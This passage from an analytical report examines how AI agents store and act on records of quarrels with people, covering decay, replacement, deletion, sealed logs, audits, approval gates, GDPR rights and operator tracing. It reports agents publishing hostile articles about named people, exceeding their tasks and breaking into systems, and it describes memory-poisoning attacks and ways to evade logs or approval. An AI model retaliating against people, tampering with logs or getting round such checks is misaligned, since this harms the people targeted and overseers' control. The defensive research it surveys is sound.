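Recalling a note is poor evidence that it is still true. Rereading its account of the refusal 48 times gives the agent no new information about Duarte. It would make more sense to renew a record only when she does something that confirms it. Another OpenClaw add-on, described in *Decay and Pruning*, ties decay to the date when a fact was last confirmed, so its effect depends on what counts as confirmation. The add-on checks every hour. Once three quarters of the time between a fact's last confirmation and its expiry date has passed, each check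 halves the fact's confidence score, and the add-on deletes the fact when the score falls below 0.1. In practice, this "soft decay" works as an earlier expiry date, because a score that starts at 1 falls to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.0625, and the fact is gone in about four hours.

A hard expiry date avoids the problem of renewal, because a 30-day record of the refusal disappears on the thirtieth day however often the agent has recalled it. But the date doesn't depend on the record's importance, so a credible threat disappears on the same schedule as a curt remark.

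Expiry also fails if the agent copies the record. Suppose that on day 29 the agent reviews its notes and writes "Duarte does not respect my work". This new record has its own 30 days, and another review could renew it. To prevent this, the software would have to give every derived note the expiry date of its oldest source.

A fresh date can also make an old claim more persuasive. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models tasks such as booking a room, where a current calendar entry listed the correct room and a stored note listed an outdated one. The two largest models ignored the note when it looked old. When it looked more recent than the calendar entry, they often followed it, and in the strongest version of the test the largest model did so every time. A date one day newer produced most of the increase. If larger models behave the same way, a summary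 written last week about a quarrel in March could outweigh an apology made in April.

### Replacing what is out of date

In the other half of that study, Hu and Ramachandran tested models on tasks that required a stored fact, such as booking the user's usual airline from three options. Without memory, the models were right 35% to 37% of the time, barely better than chance. With a correct record they were right 94% to 100% of the time, but when the record was outdated they followed it 92% to 100% of the time. An agent that forgets everything therefore loses the accuracy that correct records provide, while one that keeps everything risks acting on outdated ones. Luo and colleagues add that outdated knowledge usually fails without any obvious sign and can still look highly relevant to the question.

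Replacement is meant to retire only the records that have become wrong. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a simulated agent that had to choose the right tool for each task. Each run had four phases of 40 tasks. The right tool stayed the same in the first phase, changed a little in the second, reversed completely in the third and returned in the fourth. Nobody told the agent when a phase ended. The researchers ran this 50 times, then repeated it with programs that read real files.

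Their method labels each record with a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value, which is the current claim. When new outcomes contradict a record with the same key, the software counts them against it. Once at least three recent outcomes are available and fewer than 34% of them support the record, it goes into an archive that the agent does not search. The table gives success rates in the phase of complete reversal, in per cent:

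| Memory design | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.9 | 29.8 |
| Keep everything | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Overwrite with the latest success | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Wipe the memory after a failure | 79.6 | 77.1 |
| Retire contradicted records | 95.0 | 95.0 |

An agent that kept everything did worse than one with no memory, because its old records led it to choose the wrong tool. When Zhou and colleagues removed the retirement step from their method, its success rate in the simulation fell from 95.0% to 21.1%.

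The failure of overwriting is the most useful result for understanding quarrels. The software in this test overwrote a record only when the agent succeeded with something new, but the agent kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it seldom had the success that would have corrected its memory. An agent that avoids Duarte's library after one refusal has the same problem. Duarte may have started accepting such patches in May, but the agent will not find out unless it offers her one.

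The method sometimes retired contradicted records too soon, which slightly hurt its performance outside the reversal phase. It beat keeping everything by 74.0 percentage points in the reversal phase, but by only 16.7 points over all 160 tasks. Since the four phases were equally long, it must have done about 2.4 points worse on average in the other three.

In a third test, users' preferences changed. During the reversal, the agent that kept everything succeeded 13.8% of the time, the agent with no memory 83.7%, and a version of the method that tried out new records before relying on them 87.2%. Over the whole test, the difference between this version and the agent with no memory was within the margin of error, so for some tasks an agent loses very little by forgetting everything.

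These three tests used a simulated agent that followed fixed rules, not a language model. This isolates the effect of memory but is only weak evidence of how a model would read a contradictory file. In a fourth test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It was right 58.3% of the time when the software kept everything, and 89.0% with either simple overwriting or the new method. When a question required combining several facts, the new method scored only 4%. It scored zero on the longest histories, compared with 35% for keeping everything.

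The hardest step is deciding which records conflict. In the tool simulation, success during the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7% when a fifth of the keys were wrong. *TASK Memory* (2026) tested replacement on language models by giving them 100 memories and then revising 50. With Qwen3-8B, outdated answers fell from 53.3% to 8.7%. With Llama-3.1-8B, they disappeared, but correct answers about the revised facts also fell, from 70.0% to 59.3%. A cruder rule, which did not use a model to check whether two memories conflicted, wrongly retired 47% of the memories in a collection on a single subject. An agent's notes on one maintainer are also about a single subject, so the rule could discard the record of Duarte's thanks along with the record of her insult.

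Losing the wrong record can be dangerous. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports a case in which software filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, then overwrote it with a record of a passing cold. The record of a standing threat from a violent customer could disappear in the same way if the software filed it under "latest contact" and the customer wrote again about a delivery.

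Existing products do not reliably replace old facts with new ones. *StaleBench* (2026) found a different fault in each of four systems. A later release of Mem0 had dropped the step that decides between old and new facts, so a product may behave differently after an update than it did when an operator tested it. Graphiti made the decision but did not use it when reading from memory. LangMem either kept everything or rewrote it as a chronology, depending on the model. With one model, ERASE changed facts that the new information did not mention.

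Even if an agent replaced outdated memories perfectly, this would work better for some memories of a quarrel than for others. The agent can replace "Duarte requires time-zone tests" if she drops the requirement, but "Duarte insulted me on 2 March" stays true even if she apologises. The agent could keep a separate entry for the current state of its relationship with her and update it after an apology. Somebody would then have to decide what restores good standing, and whether an apology is enough if the harm hasn't been repaired.

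Software that overwrites an entry also destroys its history. In a test from *PACMI* (2026), one such system correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past. *MoM* (2026) shows the agent one current value for each fact but keeps every replaced value with its provenance. *MEMOIR* (2026) likewise marks old records as retired instead of deleting them. Both designs let the software reverse a change if it later turns out to have misjudged a conflict.

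### What survives deletion

Deletion on request seems to be the most thorough design, but an agent's software makes many copies. Duarte's comment may be in a transcript, a daily note, a weekly summary and an "insight" about maintainers in general. In one run of a memory system described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation, and removing a turn did not remove the memories written from it. The code of mem0, a popular product, copied the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

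In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can still reveal information after the message containing it is deleted. They gave an agent an invented secret code, had the software build a summary, and deleted the original message. One direct question then recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of codes. A matched agent that went through the same steps without seeing the code never produced it.

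This first result was partly built into the experiment, because the summaries repeated their sources word for word. In a second, more surprising experiment, Saleh and colleagues stored only the separate parts of a code, along with a public rule for combining them, yet three models reconstructed the complete code in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the software removed or rebuilt everything derived from the deleted message. The software could do that because the benchmark kept a complete record of which items were derived from which, and a real agent may not have one. The models were also small and fairly old.

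Summaries that a model has condensed keep less of the source text, but deleting that text doesn't remove what they kept. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, found that about 20% of planted codes could still be recovered from summaries after the software deleted the raw text, about the same as with no deletion. In a test of 50 cases, rewriting the summaries, deleting them or blacking out the code each brought the figure to zero.

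A model can infer a deleted fact from the records that remain. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that revealed each secret only when combined. After the software deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them, the assistant often failed to answer questions about it. But when the researchers gave the model the remaining related records, it worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets. After a model chose ten more turns to delete, 39% to 76% were still recoverable.

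A quarrel leaves similar traces. After the owner deletes every note about Duarte's comment, the agent may still have a closed patch, a remark from the owner about "that argument", and records of three later tasks in which it chose a rival library. From these it could infer that there had been a conflict. None of these studies measured whether such traces make an agent treat anyone worse, which is much harder to score than whether it can recover a code.

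Thorough deletion can also make an agent worse at answering questions. Lin and colleagues report a test of LinEra, a system that tracks everything a model could see when it wrote each memory and makes the memory unreadable if any of those sources is deleted. When the model had summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of turns erased 73.0% of derived memories, and the agent's F1 score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. An operator who expects to delete records of quarrels later should therefore have the agent write short notes about single events.

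ChatGPT users have to do some of this tracing themselves. OpenAI tells them to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The procedure is for a user's own information. Duarte has no account with the agent that wrote about her and probably doesn't know the note exists, so deletion on request helps her only if the agent's owner makes the request.

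### The case for remembering

Every design that protects Duarte also protects people who behave much worse than she did. The case for remembering is strong, but it rests on argument because there seems to be no published study of how often people exploit agents that forget.

Fraud often becomes visible only when somebody compares several incidents. A customer who falsely claims each month that a £40 parcel never arrived can take £480 a year from an agent that treats every claim as the first, because no single claim looks suspicious. The pattern is also hard to see when someone tries a slightly different trick each day to get an owner's private address, as Aditya might have done with Doug in *Agents of Chaos*.

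The prisoner's dilemma gives an idea of how much memory deterrence needs. An agent that remembers nothing cannot deter a cheat at all. Suppose instead that, with the usual payoffs, the agent remembers a betrayal for *n* rounds, defects during them and then forgives. The cheat gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each round of retaliation. If *δ* is again the chance of another round, cheating does not pay when

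*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ⁿ ≥ 1

Retaliation lasting two rounds deters if *δ* is at least 0.62. The threshold falls to 0.54 for three rounds and 0.5 for permanent retaliation. A fairly short memory therefore deters nearly as well as an endless one, which is an argument for letting memories expire over forgetting everything or remembering everything.

The calculation assumes that the cheat cannot choose when to return. If records expire after 30 days, a fraudster who knows this can come back on day 31. Expiry after a set number of interactions would be harder to wait out, if the software counted only interactions with that person. Otherwise, other customers' messages in a busy shop could make the record expire within an hour.

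Forgetting can deprive victims of evidence. Suppose someone sends threats to a user through an inbox that an agent manages. The user may later need the exact words and dates for an employer, a court or the police. An agent that stored no conflicts, or whose notes had decayed to "some unpleasant messages", would not have them. Deletion on request could be even worse if the person who sent the threats could request it.

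### A log the agent cannot read

These arguments show that somebody should keep a record, but it doesn't have to be the agent. A developer can remove a dispute from everything the agent reads and keep the original messages in a log that only authorised people can open.

Several memory designs already have part of this. The method tested by Zhou and colleagues archives the records it retires so that people can audit them. *Springdrift* (2026) halves the agent's confidence in a fact every 30 days, but it applies the decay only when the agent reads the fact, and it never deletes the log on disk. Neither record is necessarily sealed off from the agent. Kumiho, a system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, hides outdated memories from ordinary searches but returns them when somebody explicitly asks. An agent with a command line might ask for them itself or open the file.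 The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit every file in their workspace, so they could also tamper with a log kept there. A sealed log has to be on a system for which the agent has no password.

OpenAI separates the two kinds of memory to some extent. A temporary chat creates no memory for ChatGPT to use later, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them longer for security or legal reasons, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. People who delete their accounts can usually register again with the same phone number after 30 days, but not if OpenAI had disabled the account for breaking its rules. A banned user therefore cannot start over by deleting the account, and none of this requires the model to read about what the user did.

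The same arrangement would cover most of the hard cases. Ordinary software could count each customer's refund claims in the log and send the fifth to a person, while the agent saw only that the claim needed approval. A mail server could block the account that sent threats, and the victim could ask a human administrator for the originals. The agent would have no story about the customer or the sender to embellish or pass on to other agents.

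An agent that forgets would also be less able to protect itself. A counter catches repeated refund claims but probably misses a manipulator who changes tactics, and an agent with a full memory might notice the change. Somebody also has to review the log, and small operators seem unlikely to do it. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, barely supervised the agent.

The log is itself a risk because it collects many people's worst moments in one place. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that some systems should not keep complete records, because the records' likely harm outweighs their value for working out what went wrong. It suggests removing sensitive details, keeping records for less time, not collecting some of them, and permanently deleting certain kinds of events. A log of threats might justify years of storage, but Duarte's refusal needs no sealed log because anyone can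 already read her full comment on GitHub.

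## Can conflict records be inspected, corrected and kept from causing harm?

Operators are unlikely to move every record of a quarrel into a sealed log, but they can check and correct the records that remain in the agent's files and limit what the agent can do because of them. Most of the technical work on this was designed to stop attackers who plant records, so its results apply only partly to quarrels that happened.

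### Auditing one note

Suppose that by June the agent has been giving Ines Duarte's bug reports curt answers, and its owner decides to look through its files. MEMORY.md contains this entry, invented for the example:

> iduarte dislikes AI contributors and blocks their work. She closed my date patch in March for no good reason and was rude about it. Her reports aren't worth much time. If she does it again, call it out publicly.

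The owner first finds every record about the maintainer. A search for "iduarte" brings up this entry and the daily note from 2 March. The owner also searches for the maintainer's full name, her email address and the name of her library. A search by meaning for refused patches may then turn up "insights" about maintainers in general. The owner also has to read the whole persona file, because a line about standing up to gatekeepers contains no name to search for.

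The next step is to separate what happened from what the agent made of it, and to check each part against its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, recommends that memory software keep raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions apart from the start. Here the owner has to do it afterwards, with the GitHub thread open:

| Part of the entry | Kind | What the owner finds |
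|---|---|---|
| "closed my date patch in March" | Event | Correct; it was 2 March |
| "for no good reason" | Interpretation | Wrong; she asked for time-zone tests |
| "was rude about it" | Interpretation | She told the agent to stop wasting reviewers' time |
| "dislikes AI contributors and blocks their work" | Guess | No support; she never mentioned AI, and she thanked the agent on 11 March |
| "aren't worth much time" | Conclusion | The agent's own, with no source |
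| "call it out publicly" | Plan | The agent's own, with no source |

The owner also checks when the agent wrote the entry and what it was reading at the time. If the agent worked from its own daily note without reopening the thread, the mistake may have started in that note, which would then need correcting too.

The owner then runs the comparison that defines a carried conflict. They make a copy of the memory without the entry and those related to it, and give both versions of the agent the same valid bug report from Duarte, with tools that cannot reach the outside world. If the agent dismisses the report in 18 of 60 runs with the entry and in 6 of 60 without it, the entry is harming her.

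The owner can now correct the entry, restrict it or remove it. A corrected version might read:

> On 2 March 2026 iduarte closed the agent's date patch because it had no time-zone tests, and asked the agent not to waste reviewers' time. On 11 March she thanked it for a bug report. This record applies only to date patches for this library. Its source is the GitHub thread, which the owner checked on 9 June. The agent should look up her current testing policy before sending another patch.

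Restricting the entry would mean loading it only when the agent prepares a patch for her library, and not when the agent reads her bug reports. Removing an entry makes sense if the owner can find no source for it and no future use for it.

Some evidence suggests that correction works. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which agents relied less on a user's claim after notes that overstated it were edited. They also report a study of agents that built new skills from old ones. Removing only the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing everything built from them recovered more, though not all. So the owner should also correct whatever the agent later wrote based on the bad entry, then repeat the comparison with the new text.

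### Why reading the note is not enough

A note that reads fairly can still lead an agent to act unsafely. In *The Memory Trap*, the judged breadth of a note did not consistently predict unsafe action, and Liang and colleagues conclude that audits have to look at behaviour. For example, only 15% of GPT-5.6's notes on permissions contained a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, yet GPT-5.6's notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions in all four comparisons.

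*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether stored preferences make assistants leave out information that matters to a decision. Five models wrote notes after an unrelated chat in which the user had made a passing remark, and 78% to 100% of the notes turned the remark into a lasting trait. With these notes, Gemini left out important information 14 percentage points more often than with no memory. But compared with notes from the same chat without the remark, the increase was only 3 points, which could have been chance. The trait itself had a clear effect on only one model, DeepSeek.

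An auditor who had compared Gemini's notes only with an empty memory would have identified the wrong cause. The audit of Duarte's entry therefore also needs a comparison with a neutral note about her. A test of hostile drift would need the same kind of comparison.

These tests take many runs. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 30% rate of bad treatment from a 10% rate takes about 60 runs of each version, and telling 15% from 10% takes about 680. If the owner tests four versions of the memory (the original entry, the corrected one, a neutral one and no entry) on a bug report from Duarte and the same report from a stranger, 60 runs of each combination comes to 480 runs for one task. A company could afford this for a few serious cases, but someone running an agent at home almost certainly won't do it.

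A quicker first check needs only one response. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had their judge list the exact words in a response that were unsafe, check whether those words were already in the incoming message, and cite the memory record that could have supplied them. This check could show that a sneer about "another careless report" came from a note, but not that the agent would have been politer without the note. It also finds nothing when the agent just puts in less effort, because there are no unsafe words to trace.

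Even if no bad responses appear in the full comparison, the agent may still produce them. Sixty runs without a bad response are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The result also holds only for the tasks and model the owner tested, so an operator who switches models has to repeat the comparison.

Duplicate records are another trap, and one tool shows how bad it can get. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, automated the remove-and-replay test for cases where somebody has already noticed harm. For each record *mᵢ* that the agent had retrieved, the software calculates

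influence(*mᵢ*) = *h*(*y*) − *h*(*y*₋ᵢ)

where *y* is the original response, *y*₋ᵢ is the response when the software replays the request without that record, and *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. A second score picks out records that contradict others on similar subjects. The software combines the two and deletes the most suspicious records.

With GPT-4o, this clean-up cut the success rate of a memory attack from 70% to zero on a question-answering task and from 83.3% to zero on a shopping task. The influence score alone would have left the rates at 32% and 48.3%. When about a quarter of the records were malicious, though, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time on question answering and 86.7% on shopping after the clean-up. The malicious records supported one another, so removing any single one changed little.

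If a grievance appears in a daily note, in MEMORY.md and in an "insight", each copy could score zero because the other two would keep the agent hostile without it, so an auditor has to remove related records together. The contradiction score could also mislead in a quarrel, since a true record of one betrayal looks inconsistent with many records of friendly exchanges. The method needs a log of what the agent retrieved, or a way to reconstruct it.

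### Recording the source, and checking before writing

Most of this investigation would be unnecessary if the software recorded each note's source when the agent wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists what each record should include: the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed that evidence, a confidence level, and a history of changes. Without these, a later check is limited to the note's wording.

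Entries can also be checked before they are saved. Lin and colleagues make authorisation of writes one of their five requirements for governing memory, so that outside content does not enter memory as though the user had endorsed it. For notes on people, a simple version would refuse any entry that names someone unless it includes a date, a link and the situations it applies to. A program can verify that the link works and that quoted words appear on the page, but not that calling someone "rude" is fair. Liang and colleagues suggest training models to record the task, the occasion and who gave a permission. This would help with scope, but they have not tested it. Nobody seems to have tested a write check on records of disputes.

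Provenance has had more testing. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system in which every record carries a cryptographic signature that proves who wrote it, along with links to the records and sources it came from. The signature alone stopped only one of three scripted attacks. It failed, for example, when the agent summarised hostile material from outside, because the agent then signed the summary as its own work. The full system stopped all three by passing an "untrusted" label from a source to anything the agent derived from it.

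Duarte's comment came from the web, so this system would treat the agent's note about it as untrusted too. This improves on OpenClaw's nightly job, which apparently discards her words and accepts the agent's account of them.

The label can wear off, however. The software estimates how strongly each record depends on its source, as a weight between 0 and 1, and passes the label on only if the weight is above a threshold *τ*. In one of the schedules that Ouyang and Hou tested, the weight at the *k*th rewriting is

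*wₖ* = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

This gives 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With *τ* = 0.3, the label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth, so an agent that condensed its notes once a week would treat the grievance as trustworthy after five weeks. By default, the system also treats a derived record as trustworthy if the agent declares no source for it. A stricter setting prevents this but blocks some legitimate instructions that the user stored directly.

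### Memory that several people share

In an office, Duarte might use the same assistant that holds a colleague's complaint about her. *GateMem* (2026) tests assistants shared by hospital staff, office workers, students and teachers, or members of a household. It has 91 long invented histories and 2,218 test questions. Some come from people entitled to an answer, some from people who are not, and some ask about information that a user has told the assistant to forget. The overall score is

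score = *U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*)

where *U* is the share of legitimate questions answered properly, *A* is the rate of access violations and *F* is the rate at which the assistant fails to forget. The table shows GPT-5.4 with two designs, in per cent:

| Design and setting | *U* | *A* | *F* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, medical | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 80.1 |
| Full history, office | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
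| Search with access rules, medical | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 31.8 |
| Search with access rules, office | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 57.0 |

No design did well on all three counts across the benchmark. In the office setting, access rules reduced leaks but also reduced the number of useful answers. In the medical setting, they made the assistant much less useful without improving privacy.

Indirect questions caused many of the leaks. In one case, a relative asked whether a patient was the one with the dermatology appointment or the one with the sexual-health chart. The assistant marked its reply as redacted and then named the chart. "Was it Sam who complained about me?" is the same kind of question. GateMem tests forgetting only by checking the assistant's answers, so the assistant can pass while the record is still in the store. GateMem also does not measure whether the assistant treats anyone worse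 because of the records it holds.

Shared memory also raises the problem of whose reports to believe. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had simulated agents compete for votes on social media, for chatbot users or for fish, and report each other for breaking rules. Half of each population were bad actors. When any report was enough to remove the accused, honest agents in the social media and chatbot settings disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones, because the dishonest ones filed false reports. Some of the dishonest agents had only been fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, and abused the system without being told to.

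The best alternative tracked each agent's reliability over time and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily. It wrongly removed honest agents half as often while catching the same share of dishonest ones. An operator could weigh accusations in a shared memory this way, as well as requests for correction, which a dishonest party can abuse just as easily. But this method depends on finding out which reports were false, and in many quarrels the parties disagree about that.

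### Limits on what the agent can do

No audit will find every bad record, so it makes sense to limit the damage a missed one can cause. The easiest way is to give the agent an instruction, but instructions are weak safeguards. In the permission experiments by Liang and colleagues, the agents had a standing prompt to be careful with irreversible actions and "check with the user when warranted", but they often failed to do so when the notes were loaded.

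The instruction and the note are both text in the same context window, and the model weighs one against the other. An agent that can edit its own files may also be able to delete the instruction. A limit in code, such as the enforced pause in N.E.K.O., works differently. The model can request to publish an article, but a separate program decides whether to carry out the request, and no wording in the notes changes that program's rule.

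Ouyang and Hou built a gate of this kind. It blocks sensitive actions, such as emails, outbound web requests and payments, if the memory behind them derives from an untrusted source. In one test, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and read only the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex then made the sensitive tool call in 5 of 20 runs without a defence, and in none with the gate. In six banking tasks with an agent deliberately set up to be gullible, the attack succeeded every time without the gate and never with it.

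The agent completed two of the six tasks without the gate, and the same number when the gate stopped the attack with a refusal alone. It completed four when the gate replaced the attacker's payment details with ones from a trusted bill. These tests are small, but they suggest that a gate should offer a safe way to continue as well as a refusal.

The gate leaves two gaps in handling quarrels. It treats what the owner tells the agent as trusted, so the owner's accusation against a brother-in-law would pass. It also controls only actions, not omissions, so it can't stop an agent from ignoring Duarte's bug reports, which involves no sensitive tool.

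Human approval closes the first gap. Before the agent publishes anything about a named person, or contacts someone it has not written to before, the software holds the draft until a human approves it. This rule applies whether the hostility came from a note, a persona file, a planted record or the owner. Under this rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would have seen the article about Scott Shambaugh before anyone else did. Liang and colleagues propose a similar check for irreversible actions based on a remembered preference, but there seems to be no published test of requiring approval before an agent publishes something about a person.

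A program that matches names and handles would miss "a certain matplotlib maintainer", so holding every public post for approval is safer. An agent with a command line could find another way to post, so the approval program, not the agent, should keep the passwords for the blog and the email account. The approver also needs to see which memory records were in the agent's context and where they came from, or an unjustified draft may look justified.

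The human approver is the weakest part. Rathbun's operator, who had told the agent to respond by itself, would quite possibly have approved the article unread. If an agent produces dozens of drafts a day and the approver reads one in four and approves the rest unread, three out of four hostile posts will get through. An owner who is hostile to the same person will approve them all. Approval still establishes who is responsible.

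### What the law gives the person in the file

The person with the most reason to correct a conflict record usually cannot see it, but in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives someone in Duarte's position rights over it. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and an online handle can be enough to identify someone. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *Nowak* case in 2017 that this includes opinions and assessments, so even the agent's guess that Duarte "dislikes AI contributors" is her personal data.

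| Article | What it provides | Applied to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Notice when data did not come from the person directly, normally within a month | The operator should tell her, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| 15 | Access to the data and any available information on their source | She can ask for a copy |
| 16 | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | She can have "for no good reason" corrected and her reason added |
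| 17 | Erasure on certain grounds, for example when the data are no longer needed | Exceptions include free expression and legal claims |
| 18 | Restriction while the operator checks a disputed fact | The entry stays in storage, but the agent should not use it |
| 19 | Notice of corrections and erasures to those who received the data | Other agents' operators should hear about the correction, where feasible |

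An operator normally has a month to answer a request, and up to two more if the request is complicated. Article 15 gives operators a reason to record where data came from, because they cannot report a source that the software never kept. Article 17's exception for legal claims protects victims of threats, because a harasser could otherwise demand that the operator erase the evidence.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. This exemption may cover a private assistant that keeps notes on its owner's relatives. It is harder to claim for an agent that blogs and contributes to public projects, because the Court of Justice decided in *Lindqvist* (2003) that it does not cover publishing personal data to the whole internet. The GDPR may not apply to an operator outside the EU, or may not be enforceable in practice. A right to accuracy also does not settle whether Duarte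 was rude, although she can ask for her own statement to be added alongside the agent's opinion.

Requests can also be fraudulent. Someone posing as Duarte could use one to read the agent's notes about her or delete a record of threats, so the operator may ask for proof of identity if there is reasonable doubt. Duarte can use any of these rights only if she knows whom to ask, and Shambaugh had nobody to write to until Rathbun's operator came forward.

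### Tracing an agent to its operator

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from May that has since been revised, addresses that last problem. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues point out that the victim sees what the agent does but not the account behind it, while the company that hosts the model sees the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the two companies established who was responsible only after their separate investigations connected.

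The method plants a marker for the agent to read. In Duarte's case it might go like this:

1. She reports the agent to a body that the model companies recognise, such as the police or GitHub's abuse team.
2. That body posts a comment in her project containing a unique reference code, and notes when the agent reads it.
3. The agent's software sends the comment to the model as part of a prompt, and the model company logs the prompt under the operator's account.
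4. The body asks the company to search its logs for the code within a narrow window of time.
5. The company finds the account and can warn or suspend the operator, or hand over details if the law requires it.

An operator who expects this can have software rewrite all incoming text, which destroys the code. The proposal then relies on properties that survive rewriting, such as a topic or a tone. The investigators secretly choose *k* of them, and the company looks for sessions that contain at least *m*. Suppose *k* is nine, *m* is seven, and each property turns up by chance in 10% of unrelated sessions. If the properties are independent, about three in a million unrelated sessions will contain at least seven of them, so the company should expect 0.3 false matches among 100,000 sessions in the window. A match is therefore a strong lead, but somebody still has to investigate it.

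Chocron and colleagues report that simple codes gave near-perfect detection when the operator wasn't trying to hide, and that subtler markers resisted rewriting well. They tested on synthetic conversations, archived web pages and purpose-built hacking challenges.

The method cannot trace an agent that runs entirely on its operator's own computer. It also depends on companies keeping logs and agreeing to search them, and a volunteer maintainer cannot make the request alone. Rathbun's operator used models from several companies, so investigators would have had to ask each company, although only the one whose model read the comment would have found it in its logs. Someone could also use such a search to identify and silence a critic, so the proposal has the companies authenticate, limit and record requests.

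The same logs contain the text that the software sent to the model, including any notes from memory. For an attack like the one on Shambaugh, they could show whether a record of an old dispute was in the context window when the agent wrote its article, if somebody asked for them before the company deleted them.
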